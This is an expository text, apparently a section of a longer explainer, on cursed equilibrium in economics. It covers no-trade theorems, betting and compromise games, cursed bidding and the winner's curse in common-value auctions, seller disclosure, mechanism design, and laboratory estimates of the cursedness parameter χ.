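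The bet only moves money between the two of them, so it creates no gain to share. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that private information alone can't lead rational traders to make such a trade if they start from the same probabilities. Their result is one of several *no-trade theorems*, which are awkward for economists because people do seem to speculate against each other a great deal. Cursedness makes such trades possible even when only one trader is cursed, as in this example, where Ben makes no mistake.

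### Why cursed trade can never be common knowledge

Anna and Ben trade in state 2 but not in states 1 or 3. Eyster and Rabin show in Proposition 4 that two sides in a cursed equilibrium cannot trade in every state, because it can't be *common knowledge* that both accept a trade, whatever the value of χ. Common knowledge means that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

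Suppose it were common knowledge in some state that both traders accept the trade. Consider all the states that either trader thinks possible, those that either thinks the other might think possible, and so on. Both traders must accept in all of these states, or one of them would have some doubt at some step. They are therefore pooling, so even a fully cursed trader values the trade correctly. Each accepts only if they expect to gain given what they know, since Eyster and Rabin assume that a trader who expects to break even refuses. Both traders must then gain on average over these states, which is impossible because whatever one wins the other loses. It therefore cannot be common knowledge that both accept.

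The traders can still both know that they will trade. In another of Eyster and Rabin's examples, each trader has the same information as before but the payments are different. Ben pays Anna $1 in state 1, Anna pays Ben $2 in state 2, and Ben pays Anna $3 in state 3. If both are fully cursed, Anna always accepts and Ben refuses only in state 3. In state 1, both know that they will trade, because Anna knows the state and so knows that Ben will accept, and Ben knows that Anna always accepts. But Ben doesn't know that Anna knows they will trade. He thinks that the state might be 2, in which case she would not know whether it was 3, and so whether he would refuse.

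The proposition rules out cursed people trading in every state, but it doesn't otherwise limit how often they trade. Its main use is to distinguish cursedness from another explanation of speculation, that traders disagree. If Anna and Ben start from different probabilities, they can trade in every state, each aware that the other is willing and convinced that the other is wrong.

### Disagreement or neglected information?

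Common knowledge is hard to observe, so looking for it is a difficult way to test the two explanations. In *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* (2026), Eyster, Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin find that the explanations also differ on the direction of trade. They study traders with different starting beliefs who can write a wide range of contracts with each other, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. They show that these traders trade in the direction of their disagreements, not their private information.

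One of their results is that if both traders could expect to gain from a trade in one direction, they could still expect to gain from a trade in the same direction after swapping information. The traders will never agree to trade in the opposite direction, as long as they take full advantage of their disagreements. For example, an investor who has always thought more highly of a company than another investor does will tend to be the buyer, whichever of them has read the latest report.

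Cursed traders behave differently. Suppose Anna and Ben swap information, so that Ben can now recognize state 1 and Anna state 3. There is no longer any state in which they both want the original bet. In states 1 and 2, Anna knows she would have to pay, and in state 3, Ben thinks he is more likely to lose than to win much. The reverse bet, in which Ben pays Anna in states 1 and 2 and collects from her in state 3, puts him in exactly the position she was in before. If he is as cursed as she was, he accepts, and swapping their information has reversed the trade.

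According to the paper, failing to account for others' information can explain trading patterns that differing beliefs can't. An earlier version of its abstract adds that, when beliefs differ, private information often impedes trade in the same way as when they agree. The results suggest an experiment in which researchers swap the traders' information and see whether buyers become sellers. They don't show how much real speculation comes from neglecting others' information and how much from differing beliefs, and both could easily contribute in markets with many traders.

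### Betting in the laboratory

Sonsino, Erev and Gilat introduced a betting game with a similar structure in an unpublished 2002 paper. Søvik (2009) ran two versions of it in *Strength of dominance and depths of reasoning*. The game has four equally likely states. Two players decide at the same time whether to bet, and the bet takes place only if both choose to bet. In the first version, each player gets 1 if there is no bet.

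| State | Player 1's payoff from the bet | Player 2's payoff from the bet | Player 1 knows | Player 2 knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | −32 | A or B | A |
| B | −28 | 28 | A or B | B or C |
| C | 20 | −20 | C or D | B or C |
| D | −16 | 16 | C or D | D |

Judged on private information alone, the bet looks good to both players in almost every case. It pays player 1 an average of 2, whatever player 1's private information is. It pays player 2 an average of 4 when the state is B or C, and 16 when it is D. Player 2 has an obvious reason to refuse only in state A.

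That one refusal is enough to prevent all betting. Since player 2 won't bet in A, a player 1 who knows that the state is A or B can only end up betting in B, where he would lose 28. So player 1 should refuse. Then a player 2 who knows that the state is B or C can only end up betting in C, and should refuse as well. Finally, a player 1 who knows that the state is C or D can only end up betting in D, and should also refuse, even though player 2 is willing to bet in that state.

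If both players are fully cursed, the unraveling never starts. There is an equilibrium in which player 1 always bets and player 2 refuses only in state A, so the bet takes place in three states out of four. Partial cursedness does not go nearly as far. Take player 1 in A or B, and suppose that player 2 bets in B but not in A. If player 2 bets, a cursed player 1 gives probability χ/2 to A, so the bet seems to be worth

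32 · χ/2 − 28 · (1 − χ/2) = 30χ − 28.

This exceeds the payoff of 1 from not betting only if χ is above 29/30. If player 1 refuses to bet there, a player 2 who knows that the state is B or C bets only if χ is at least 7/8. Below 7/8, no bet takes place in equilibrium. By comparison, a χ of 2/3 was enough for the car buyer to make the mistake.

Cohen and Li reanalyzed Søvik's results and found that a substantial share of players nevertheless bet in each of the three situations where the chain of reasoning implies they should refuse. When player 1 knew that the state was A or B, the betting rate halved in later rounds. Players bet more in the situations where less cursedness is enough to make betting attractive, which fits the theory, but the chain of reasoning is also longer in those situations. People who can follow two steps but not three or four would produce much the same ranking of betting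 rates. Søvik had set out to study this depth of reasoning.

In her second version, a player who chose to bet when the other refused got 0 instead of 1. This small penalty reduced betting by 20 to 27 percentage points in those three situations over the 24 rounds. Cohen and Li show that only highly cursed players should still bet under the new rule, so a population with different values of χ could produce the drop. The drop is only modest support for cursedness, though, because anyone who thinks the other player may refuse has a reason to bet less once a refused bet lowers their payoff.

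### Separating cursedness from noise and overconfidence

Some of these bets may have been careless. Magnani and Oprea (2026), in *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, designed an experiment to measure how much trade comes from neglecting the other side's information and how much has other causes. They gave 250 people recruited online a red or blue object each. One color was worth $10 and the other $2. Each person also got a clue about which color was worth more, and the clue was right 70 percent of the time. They could then swap with someone who had the other color and a separate clue, if both agreed and each paid a $2 fee.

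Suppose your clue points to the other object as the valuable one. Based on that clue alone, swapping gains you $3.20 on average before the fee and $1.20 after it. But your counterpart should want to swap only if their clue points to your object. The clues then cancel out and the two objects are equally likely to be worth $10, so you each pay $2 for a swap that gains neither of you anything on average. In equilibrium, players swap on a clue like yours only if χ is at least 0.625.

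Sixty-six percent of subjects agreed to swap when they had such a clue. Magnani and Oprea also asked subjects what they would do if they could see both clues. When the clues canceled out, about a third still wanted to swap, even though they no longer had to infer anything from the other person's agreement. Between 10 and 20 percent swapped when their own clue favored keeping their object, which is hard to explain except as random error. From these comparisons, Magnani and Oprea estimate that between 33 and 54 percent of subjects ignored what the other person's agreement would reveal. Others gave their own clue too much weight, and many subjects seem to have made more than one kind of mistake.

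In another set of tasks, the accuracy of a person's clues depended on their score in a visual puzzle test, so overconfident people had a reason to trust their own clues too much. Subjects traded more in these tasks, but Magnani and Oprea found no relationship between the increase and how much people overrated themselves relative to others. Eyster and Rabin's case against overconfidence as an explanation was weakest for trades between two people who both have private information, and this result strengthens it.

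### The compromise game

Cursedness can also lead people to compromise when they should fight. In *The Compromise Game*, Palfrey and Carrillo (2009) study two players who each know only their own strength and choose whether to fight or compromise. If either fights, the stronger player gets a high payoff and the weaker one a low payoff. If both compromise, each gets a payoff in between.

In the only equilibrium, everyone fights, even the weak. For the strongest player who would ever compromise, the choice matters only if the opponent compromises too. Such an opponent is almost certainly weaker, so this player should fight instead. The same argument then applies to the next strongest player, and so on down to the weakest.

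A cursed player does not fully see that an opponent who compromises is probably weak. Suppose that strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the stronger player gets 1 in a fight and the weaker gets 0, and that a compromise pays each of them M. Let s* be the strength below which players compromise. A player at s* thinks that an opponent who compromises is weaker with probability χs* + (1 − χ). Setting this equal to M, so that the player is indifferent between fighting and compromising, gives

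s* = 1 − (1 − M)/χ.

If a compromise gives each player a payoff of M = 0.5, fully cursed players compromise when their strength is below 0.5, and players with χ = 0.8 compromise when their strength is below 0.375. If M is only 0.4, these cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.25. Players whose χ is no more than 1 − M always fight, as rational players do.

Palfrey and Carrillo observed frequent compromise in their experiment, and more fighting when compromise paid less. In the rational equilibrium, nobody ever compromises, whatever compromise pays. Cursedness predicts both findings, but random error could also produce them, since fighting by mistake costs less when compromise pays little. Palfrey and Carrillo also had some pairs move one after the other, and first movers fought less than second movers. Seeing the opponent compromise, rather than having to imagine it, may make it easier for second movers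 to work out that the opponent is weak.

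## How do cursed bidders bid in common-value auctions?

The buyer in the takeover game faced a single informed seller, but in a common-value auction every bidder has some information and needs to consider what all the others know. Whether cursed bidders pay too much depends on the number of bidders and on how their information relates to the object's value.

Eyster and Rabin study the sale of one object that is worth the same to everyone. Each bidder has a *signal*, such as an estimate of the oil under a tract, and a higher signal is evidence of a higher value. The bidders are identical apart from their signals, and they care only about their average profit.

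Two estimates of the object's value determine how a bidder with signal x will bid:

- r(x) is the expected value given the bidder's own signal and nothing else.
- v(x, y) is the expected value given that the bidder's own signal is x and the highest signal among the rivals is y.

### Bids in a second-price auction

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid therefore affects whether they win, but not what they pay if they do. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber showed in 1982 that there is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which a bidder with signal x bids v(x, x), the expected value if the strongest rival's signal is also x.

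To see why, suppose that the rivals all bid this way and that the highest signal among them is y. The price is then v(y, y), while the object is worth v(x, y) on average. Since v rises with the bidder's own signal, winning is profitable exactly when x is above y, which is also exactly when a bid of v(x, x) wins.

For cursed bidders, one applies the same argument to the χ-virtual game, which replaces the object's value with a weighted average of the true value and r(x). If the strongest rival has signal y, the object then seems to be worth (1 − χ)v(x, y) + χr(x). The cursed bid (Proposition 5) is this amount with y equal to x:

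b(x) = (1 − χ) v(x, x) + χ r(x).

In a second-price auction, a fully cursed bidder bids r(x). According to *Cursed Rationalizability*, this bidder doesn't need to predict what the rivals will do, because the object has a fixed private value of r(x) in the virtual game, and no bid can do better than one's private value.

As χ rises, the bid changes at the rate r(x) − v(x, x). For a bidder with a very low signal, this is usually positive. If the strongest rival has the same low signal, nobody has a better one, which is worse news than the low signal alone. A cursed bidder misses this and bids too much. For a bidder with the highest possible signal, it is good news that a rival has that signal too, and a cursed bidder who misses this bids too little. (After Proposition 5, Eyster and Rabin state the reverse, that high signals lead to overbidding and low signals to underbidding. The derivative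 in their next sentence shows that they mixed up the two.)

Between these extremes, the number of bidders matters. With two bidders, supposing that the strongest rival has signal x means supposing something about one person. With ten, it also means supposing that the other eight rivals have signals below x. The bad news therefore tends to outweigh the good as the number of bidders grows, and in many auctions it does so at almost every signal. Crawford and Iriberri treat underbidding as an exception to the usual overbidding.

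### Two bidders: when the seller gains and when the seller loses

Christopher Avery and John Kagel ran an experiment with a simple two-bidder auction. Each bidder's signal is equally likely to be any amount from $1 to $4, and the object is worth the sum of the two signals. A bidder with signal x who supposes that the rival has the same signal values the object at 2x. On the bidder's own signal alone, it is worth x + 2.5, because the rival's signal is $2.50 on average. The cursed bid is therefore

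b(x) = (1 − χ) · 2x + χ(x + 2.5) = (2 − χ)x + 5χ/2.

Cursedness raises bids at signals below $2.50 and lowers them at signals above.

| Signal | Rational bid | Fully cursed bid | Average profit per win, both rational | Profit per win, both fully cursed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $0.25 | −$1.00 |
| $2.50 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.75 | $0.00 |
| $3.50 | $7.00 | $6.00 | $1.25 | $1.00 |
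| $4.00 | $8.00 | $6.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |

The last column needs no averaging because a fully cursed winner's profit doesn't depend on the loser's signal. If the winner's signal is x and the loser's is y, the winner gets an object worth x + y and pays y + 2.5, for a profit of x − 2.5. A fully cursed bidder who wins with a signal below $2.50 is therefore certain to lose money. A rational winner pays 2y and earns x − y, which is never negative.

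The bidder with the lower signal sets the price, and the lower of the two signals is $2 on average. The expected price is therefore

(2 − χ) · 2 + 5χ/2 = 4 + χ/2,

which rises from $4 with rational bidders to $4.50 with fully cursed ones. The object is worth $5 on average, so the winner's average profit falls from $1 to 50 cents. Bidders with low signals suffer badly, but the average winner still makes money, so by the strict definition this auction has no winner's curse.

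A variant of this auction shows that cursed bidders can also underreact. Suppose one bidder gets an extra dollar from winning. If fully cursed, she bids x + 3.5 instead of x + 2.5 and, according to *Cursed Rationalizability*, wins about 78 percent of the time. With rational bidders, she wins every time. If some bid were the best choice for her at one signal and for her rival at another, it would have to equal what the object is worth to each of them when they tie. But in a tie, the object is worth a dollar more to her than to him, so their bids can't overlap.

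Eyster and Rabin also give an example in which cursedness costs the seller money. Each of the two signals is now equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the object is worth the *lower* of the two. If both bidders have signal x, the object is worth x, so v(x, x) = x. A bidder who looks only at their own signal expects x when the rival's signal is higher, which has probability 1 − x, and x/2 on average when it is lower:

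r(x) = x(1 − x) + x · x/2 = x − x²/2.

The cursed bid is x − χx²/2, which is below the rational bid at every signal above 0. The bidder with the lower signal again sets the price. That signal averages 1/3 and its square averages 1/6, so the expected price is 1/3 − χ/12. This price falls from 1/3 with rational bidders to 1/4 with fully cursed ones.

The cursed bidder worries that the rival's signal might be low, which would make the object worth less than x. A rational bidder knows that a rival with a low signal also bids low, so the price falls along with the value. Rational winners in fact pay exactly what the object is worth and earn nothing, while fully cursed winners earn 1/12 on average. When both bidders make the mistake, both profit from it. (If the object is worth the higher of the two signals, cursed bidders overbid instead, and experimenters have used that auction to study the cause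 of the error.)

### How many bidders does a winner's curse need?

In any second-price auction of this kind, the bidder with the second-highest signal sets the price. If Y stands for that signal, the expected price is

(1 − χ) E[v(Y, Y)] + χ E[r(Y)],

where E means the average over all the signals that might occur. The first average is the price that rational bidders would pay, and it can't exceed the object's average value, because rational bidders would rather not bid than lose money. A winner's curse therefore requires the second average, the price that fully cursed bidders would pay, to be above the object's average value.

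As the number of bidders grows, the second-highest signal approaches the highest signal that anyone could receive. Eyster and Rabin assume that, however many bidders there are, such a signal on its own suggests a value at least some fixed amount above the average. They also assume that competition pushes the rational price up toward the average value. The part of the expected price that reflects rational bidding then approaches the average value, while the part that reflects the signal alone stays above it. So for any χ above 0, however small, winners lose money on average once there are enough bidders (Proposition 6).

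The assumption about informative signals excludes some auctions. Suppose the object is worth the lowest of n signals between 0 and 1. Its average value is 1/(n + 1), and a bidder with the highest possible signal expects it to be worth 1/n. The difference between these values shrinks to zero as n grows, so the proposition does not apply.

The second-highest signal is the middle one with three bidders and the lower one with two. If bidders' estimates r(x) are spread symmetrically around their average, the middle of three estimates equals the object's value on average, and the lower of two is below it. Both parts of the expected price are then at or below the average value, so a winner's curse needs at least four bidders (Proposition 8). Under the same assumption, the seller's revenue rises with χ if there are at least three bidders (Proposition 7). The auction for the lower of two signals shows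 why revenue may not rise with only two.

Eyster and Rabin don't think that symmetry in the distribution of signals has any economic meaning, but most auction experiments satisfy it. Without it, three bidders can be enough for a winner's curse. Suppose that three independent signals between 0 and 1 have a density of 2x, so high signals are more likely than low ones, and that the object is worth their sum. Each signal averages 2/3, so the object is worth 2 on average. But the middle of the three signals averages 24/35, slightly more than 2/3. In a second-price auction, fully cursed bidders therefore pay 24/35 + 4/3 on average, or about 2.02, and lose money. Two bidders can never suffer a winner's curse in the symmetric equilibrium of a second-price auction, because the lower of two estimates can't exceed the mean estimate on average.

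The theory predicts that small groups can make money and large groups lose it even when χ is the same for both. Finding this pattern in an experiment therefore need not mean that people think less clearly when they face more rivals.

### The first-price auction and the break-even point

In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays their own bid. The best-known experimental design comes from *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986). The object's value s can lie anywhere in a wide range, and each of n bidders gets a signal that is equally likely to be any amount within a/2 of s. If a is $24, for example, every signal is within $12 of s.

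Away from the ends of the range, a signal is right on average, so r(x) = x. If the strongest rival also has signal x and the other n − 2 are below it, x is probably too high, and the expected value is

v(x, x) = x − a/2 + a/n.

With two bidders this is just x. With very many, it approaches x − a/2, the lowest value that could have produced the signal.

A cursed bidder therefore acts as if the object were worth V = (1 − χ)(x − a/2 + a/n) + χx when tied with the strongest rival. Bidding V would leave no profit in such a case, so the bidder has to decide how far below V to go. Raising the bid by a small amount d costs d whenever the bidder would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. It also wins some extra auctions, with probability d/a, each of which seems to bring a profit of V − b. At the best bid, the cost and the gain are equal:

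d/n = (V − b) · d/a, so b = V − a/n.

Substituting for V gives the bid

b(x) = x − a/2 + χa(n − 2)/(2n).

The exact formula has one more term, which is negligible unless the signal is close to the bottom of the range.

A rational bidder in this auction bids a/2 below their signal, however many rivals there are. Christensen (2008), in *Cursed Equilibrium Revisited*, explains that more competition is a reason to bid higher, but winning against more people is worse news about the object's value, and these two effects cancel out. A fully cursed bidder responds only to the competition and bids a/n below their signal, where n is the number of bidders, so their bid rises with n. When a is $24, this bidder bids $8 below their signal with three bidders but only about $3.40 below it with seven.

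The bidder with the highest signal wins, and this signal is above the true value by a(n − 1)/(2(n + 1)) on average. Adding that to the value and applying the bid formula gives the expected price:

s + a(n − 1)/(2(n + 1)) − a/2 + χa(n − 2)/(2n) = s − a/(n + 1) + χa(n − 2)/(2n).

The winner's expected profit is the value minus this price:

a · [1/(n + 1) − χ(n − 2)/(2n)].

Winners break even when the bracket is zero, which happens at

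χ = 2n / ((n + 1)(n − 2)).

| Bidders | Profit at χ = 0 | Profit at χ = 0.5 | Profit at χ = 1 | Break-even χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 | None |
| 4 | $4.80 | $1.80 | −$1.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | $4.00 | $0.40 | −$3.20 | 0.56 |
| 6 | $3.43 | −$0.57 | −$4.57 | 0.43 |
| 7 | $3.00 | −$1.29 | −$5.57 | 0.35 |

The profits are calculated for a = $24. With three bidders, the formula puts the break-even χ at 1.5, but χ cannot exceed 1, so even fully cursed winners make money. With four bidders, only very cursed winners lose money. With seven, a χ of 0.35 is enough to reduce the profit to zero.

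Christensen also solves the formula for n to find how many bidders it takes to produce a winner's curse. The answer is six at χ = 0.5 and 22 at χ = 0.1. Profits alone are therefore a poor guide to whether bidders understand the auction. A group of four with χ = 0.5 looks successful, but its winners earn $3 less than rational bidders would.

The amount of uncertainty, a, multiplies the winner's profit but does not affect whether it is positive. If χ is below the break-even point, less precise signals increase the winner's profit and reduce the seller's revenue. If χ is above it, less precise signals increase both the winner's loss and the seller's revenue.

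### What should a seller do?

Milgrom and Weber found that, with rational bidders, a second-price auction brings in at least as much revenue as a first-price auction. They also found that an English auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains, brings in at least as much as either. Eyster and Rabin point out that this ranking also holds for cursed bidders, because the χ-virtual game is itself an auction of the kind Milgrom and Weber studied.

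In Kagel and Levin's design, a second-price auction brings in a/(n(n + 1)) more than a first-price auction, whatever the value of χ. The difference is $1.20 with four bidders when a is $24. Because winners pay more in the second-price auction, the winner's curse appears at a lower χ. With four bidders, winners break even at a χ of 0.6 in a second-price auction, compared with 0.8 in a first-price auction.

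The English auction's advantage over the second-price auction depends on what bidders infer when they see others drop out. Fully cursed bidders infer nothing, so they pay the same in both formats. The ranking also assumes that χ, the degree of cursedness, is the same in both, but people may learn more from bids they can see than from bids they have to imagine, as in Cohen and Li's model of sequential play.

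Cursedness has a larger effect on whether sellers should reveal what they know about the object. Milgrom and Weber's *linkage principle* implies that a seller facing rational bidders raises expected revenue by committing to reveal all of this information. With less uncertainty, bidders worry less about overpaying if they win, so they bid more aggressively.

The advice that sellers should disclose their information fails whenever there is a winner's curse. If the seller revealed the object's exact value, everyone would bid that value, and the seller would receive exactly that amount. Under a winner's curse, the winner on average pays more than the object is worth, so full disclosure would reduce the seller's revenue.

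Partial disclosure can also backfire. Suppose the bidders in a second-price auction with Kagel and Levin's signals and a = $24 are fully cursed. Each bids their own signal. The seller also has a signal z, as accurate as any bidder's, and can publish it. If the seller does, a bidder with signal x estimates the value at (x + z)/2. Since z is right on average, publishing it halves the average gap between the price and the true value.

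| Bidders | Average price minus value, z secret | Average price minus value, z published |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −$4.00 | −$2.00 |
| 3 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 4 | $2.40 | $1.20 |
| 7 | $6.00 | $3.00 |

With two bidders, the bidder who sets the price is too pessimistic, and publishing the signal z raises the seller's revenue. With four or more, that bidder is too optimistic, and publishing z corrects the error and lowers revenue. A seller who wanted to exploit this would need to know roughly how cursed the bidders are, because hiding z from rational bidders would reduce revenue.

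### Outcomes that only cursed players will accept

Sellers can also choose many rules besides these auction formats. *Mechanism design* studies which outcomes a designer can bring about by choosing the rules of a game when the players have private information. With rational players, the outcome has to be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no type expects to do better with the outcome intended for another type. Otherwise, players of one type would act like another, and the designer's plan would fail.

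Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, asks whether designers can escape this limit when players have mistaken beliefs about each other. Under many theories of such mistakes they can't, at least if the rules must always lead to the outcome the designer wants for each combination of types, but cursed equilibrium is an exception.

Rubbini demonstrates this with a two-player game. Each player decides whether to join a project, and each has type 1 or −1 with equal probability. A player who stays out gets a payoff of zero. A player who joins gets a payoff equal to their own type, plus three times the other player's type if the other stays out. The designer wants players of type 1 to join and players of type −1 to stay out.

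A type 1 player gets 1 if the other player also joins. If the other player stays out, they must be type −1, and the player who joined gets 1 − 3 = −2. Joining is therefore worth −1/2 on average, so type 1 players would rather stay out, as type −1 players do. The outcome is not incentive compatible, so no set of rules can make it an equilibrium for rational players.

A fully cursed player of type 1 thinks that someone who stays out has an average type, 0, and so expects to gain 1 by joining. A partly cursed player of type 1 expects to gain 1 − 1.5(1 − χ). When χ is above 1/3, this gain is positive and the designer's intended outcome is the only cursed equilibrium, but only because players of type 1 misjudge their gain from joining.

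Fully cursed bidders in Avery and Kagel's auction are in a similar position. A bidder with a signal of $2 loses 50 cents with every win and would do better to bid as if the signal were $1, the lowest possible, because bidders with that signal never win and so lose nothing. Rational bidders would not accept this assignment of the object and payments.

Rubbini also shows that the exception disappears under private values, where incentive compatibility is as necessary for cursed players as for rational ones. This limits how far a designer can exploit cursedness. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied trade between a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an object is worth to them, when either might value it more. They proved that no rules can guarantee trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, unless someone outside the deal covers a loss or one of the two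 risks being worse off for taking part. Because this result concerns private values, it applies to cursed traders too.

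## Do bidders in the laboratory and in oil auctions behave this way?

In 1983, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson published an experiment in which they auctioned jars to MBA students at Boston University. Every jar was worth $8.00, though some held paper clips, valued at four cents each, instead of coins. Thaler reports that they held 48 auctions, four in each of 12 classes, and offered a $2 prize in each class for the best guess of a jar's value. The guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average.

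The students underestimated the jar's value on average, which should have protected them from losses. They lost money anyway, presumably because those with the highest estimates bid close to their estimates. This is a winner's curse even by the strict definition, but the experiment can't measure how cursed the students were, because nobody can calculate what a rational bidder with the same private impression of the jar would have bid. To estimate χ, experimenters have to give bidders signals whose accuracy everyone knows.

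### Two bidders

Avery and Kagel's 1997 experiment meets this condition. The object is worth the sum of two signals, each between $1 and $4. Eyster and Rabin reanalyzed the bids of 23 inexperienced subjects, who had seven practice auctions, and of 14 who returned after 25 auctions. The table's last two columns come from the straight lines that best fit each group's bids.

| Signal | Rational bid | Fully cursed bid | Inexperienced bidders | Experienced bidders |
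|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.50 | $3.95 | $3.33 |
| $2.50 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.45 | $5.30 |
| $4.00 | $8.00 | $6.50 | $6.95 | $7.26 |

Both groups bid too much with low signals and too little with high ones, as cursedness predicts. But with a signal of $2.50, both groups bid more than $5.00, the equilibrium bid for every value of χ. Some subjects bid more than their signal plus $4, the most the object could be worth. Cursedness can't explain these bids, because no belief about the rival's signal would justify them.

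Eyster and Rabin estimated χ without assuming that the subjects were in equilibrium. They worked out from the data which signals tended to lead to each bid, then found the χ at which a cursed response to those bids, plus random error, best matched the subjects' own bids. The best fit was 1.48 for inexperienced bidders (95 percent confidence interval 1.32 to 1.64) and 0.63 for experienced bidders (0.59 to 0.67).

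A χ above 1 has no meaning within the theory. Consider a bidder with a signal of $2 who imagines tying with the rival, which in equilibrium means the rival's signal is also $2. A fully cursed bidder learns nothing from the tie and expects $2.50. With χ at 1.48, the bidder would expect 1.48 × 2.50 − 0.48 × 2 = $2.74, so the tie would raise the bidder's estimate even though it is bad news about the value. These subjects more likely neglected what winning reveals and also bid too much for some other reason. For the inexperienced group, moving χ from 0 to 1 improved the fit far more than moving it from 1 to 1.48.

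Estimates of χ varied widely across individuals. Seventeen of the 23 inexperienced subjects had estimates above 1, four were between 0 and 1, and two were negative. Two of the estimates were in the hundreds, with margins of error so large that the bids are almost useless for inferring χ for those people. Among the 14 experienced subjects, eight had estimates from 0 to 1, and the data were compatible with χ = 0 for only three. One of those three consistently bid more than the object could be worth, so compatibility with χ = 0 is little evidence that this subject was rational.

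The auction is simple enough to rule out several other explanations. Bidders can't be overconfident about their information, because each knows exactly what their own half of the object is worth. They may disagree about how likely different signals are, but bidding twice one's signal is an equilibrium whatever the probabilities. Risk aversion doesn't change this equilibrium either, because a rational winner never loses money.

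Eyster and Rabin can't rule out the alternative that bidders here prefer to bid near the middle of the range. The object is worth between $2 and $8, and people who like to bid near $5 would raise low bids and lower high ones, just as cursed bidders do.

In an experiment, Turocy and Cason (2015) varied how much each bidder's value depended on the other's signal, from not at all to the case where the object was worth the sum of both signals. The rational bid stayed the same throughout. Bidders who bid near the middle out of habit would have no reason to change their bids, but cursed equilibrium predicts that bidders with low signals will bid more as values become more interdependent. Bids did change, which gave cursed equilibrium some support. However, the seller earned most at intermediate levels of interdependence, which neither cursed equilibrium nor Bayesian Nash equilibrium predicts.

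### Larger groups

A pull toward the middle also doesn't explain the bids in Kagel and Levin's 1986 first-price auctions, where bidders overbid at all signal levels. Eyster and Rabin estimated χ in 15 treatments by finding the value whose equilibrium bid function was closest to the actual bids. The averages below weight each treatment by its number of bids.

| Bidders | Bids | Average χ | Range of χ across treatments | Winner's average profit |
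|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 1.63 | 1.35 to 2.03 | $4.94 |
| 4 | 316 | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.89 | $4.50 |
| 5 | 115 | 0.41 | 0.38 to 0.60 | $2.04 |
| 6 | 198 | 0.64 | 0.51 to 0.88 | $1.19 |
| 7 | 264 | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.70 | −$0.66 |

Profits fall steadily as groups grow, and with seven bidders the average winner loses money. The theory predicts this decline even if χ stays the same, and consistent with that, the estimates of χ show no upward trend as groups grow. Thaler instead took the decline as a sign that subjects don't see that they should be more cautious against more rivals. He notes that large groups lost 88 cents per auction when rational bidders would have made $4.68.

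The profits fit the theory only loosely. With six bidders, winners should lose money on average at any χ above 0.43, but the winners in these auctions made money with an average χ of 0.64. There were only about 33 such auctions, so luck may explain some of the difference.

The three-bidder estimates are a more serious problem. In one treatment, signals lie within $18 of the object's value (a = $36), so a rational bidder in a group of three bids $18 below their signal, and a fully cursed one bids $12 below. The estimate of 1.59 for this treatment means subjects bid only about $8.50 below their signals.

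Part of the explanation may be that bidders in first-price auctions also bid too much when values are private, where cursedness has no effect. Crawford and Iriberri therefore propose a single theory, based on limited strategic reasoning, to explain overbidding under both private and common values. If people generally bid high in first-price auctions, that habit will inflate estimates of χ.

This distortion is largest in small groups. Raising every bid by a dollar, for whatever reason, adds 2n/(a(n − 2)) to the estimated χ. When a is $36, the increase is 0.17 with three bidders and 0.08 with seven. If three fully cursed bidders also habitually added about $3.50 to each bid, their apparent χ would rise from 1 to 1.59.

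Christensen designed an experiment to measure χ, and his results show the same pattern. Each of 32 economics students in Bergen bid in 40 auctions, 20 in groups of four and 20 in groups of eight. He kept the uncertainty constant at a = 50 kroner. The average χ was 1.33, and only three students had an estimate significantly below 1. In the two sessions, χ averaged 1.47 and 1.60 with four bidders, but 1.06 and 1.20 with eight. χ was lower in the larger group for 27 of the 32 students.

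These students did not bid more wisely in larger groups. On average they bid 5 or 6 kroner below their signal and hardly adjusted this to the number of rivals, although to break even they needed to bid about 15 kroner below it with four bidders and 20 with eight. Christensen suggests that the most naive bidders bid their signal, without working out how much lower they could bid and still win. He replaces the fully cursed bid with the signal and places each student's bid on a scale from the rational bid to the signal. On this scale, 27 of the 32 students fall within the permitted range, and group size makes less difference. The change suits his data well, but it drops the assumption that bidders correctly predict how others bid, which is half of the definition of a cursed player.

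Christensen also found that winners were more cursed than other bidders, with an average χ of 1.76. People who overbid win more often, so the average bidder's χ can understate the effect of cursedness on prices. The bidder with the highest signal won only 52 percent of the auctions, but would always win in an equilibrium where everyone has the same χ.

Another experiment suggests that how people think about uncertain amounts also matters. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares ordinary common-value auctions with strategically equivalent ones in which bidders are uncertain about a probability instead of a value. Subjects tended to bid more than the object's expected value given their own signal in the first kind, and less than the Bayesian Nash bid in the second. If cursedness were the explanation, χ would have to be above 1 in the first kind and below 0 in the second. Subjects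 can't be bidding differently because they neglect what rivals know, since rivals' bids are equally informative in both.

### What does experience teach?

According to EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, inexperienced bidders in common-value auctions earn zero or negative profits on average, and many go bankrupt. Kagel and Levin's 1986 subjects had all taken part in at least one earlier experiment of this kind, which may be one reason why the estimates of χ are lower for them than for Christensen's students.

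The fall in χ from 1.48 to 0.63 in Avery and Kagel's auction also suggests that people learn. But only 14 of the 23 subjects came back, and those who had lost money may have been less keen to return. Some of the fall could therefore come from a change in who was bidding.

Kagel and Richard (2001), in *Super-Experienced Bidders in First-Price Common-Value Auctions*, found that very experienced bidders avoided the losses of the winner's curse but still earned less than half of what they would have in Bayesian Nash equilibrium. If cursedness were the only error, earnings that low would imply a χ above 0.4 with four bidders, or above about 0.18 with seven, in Kagel and Levin's design.

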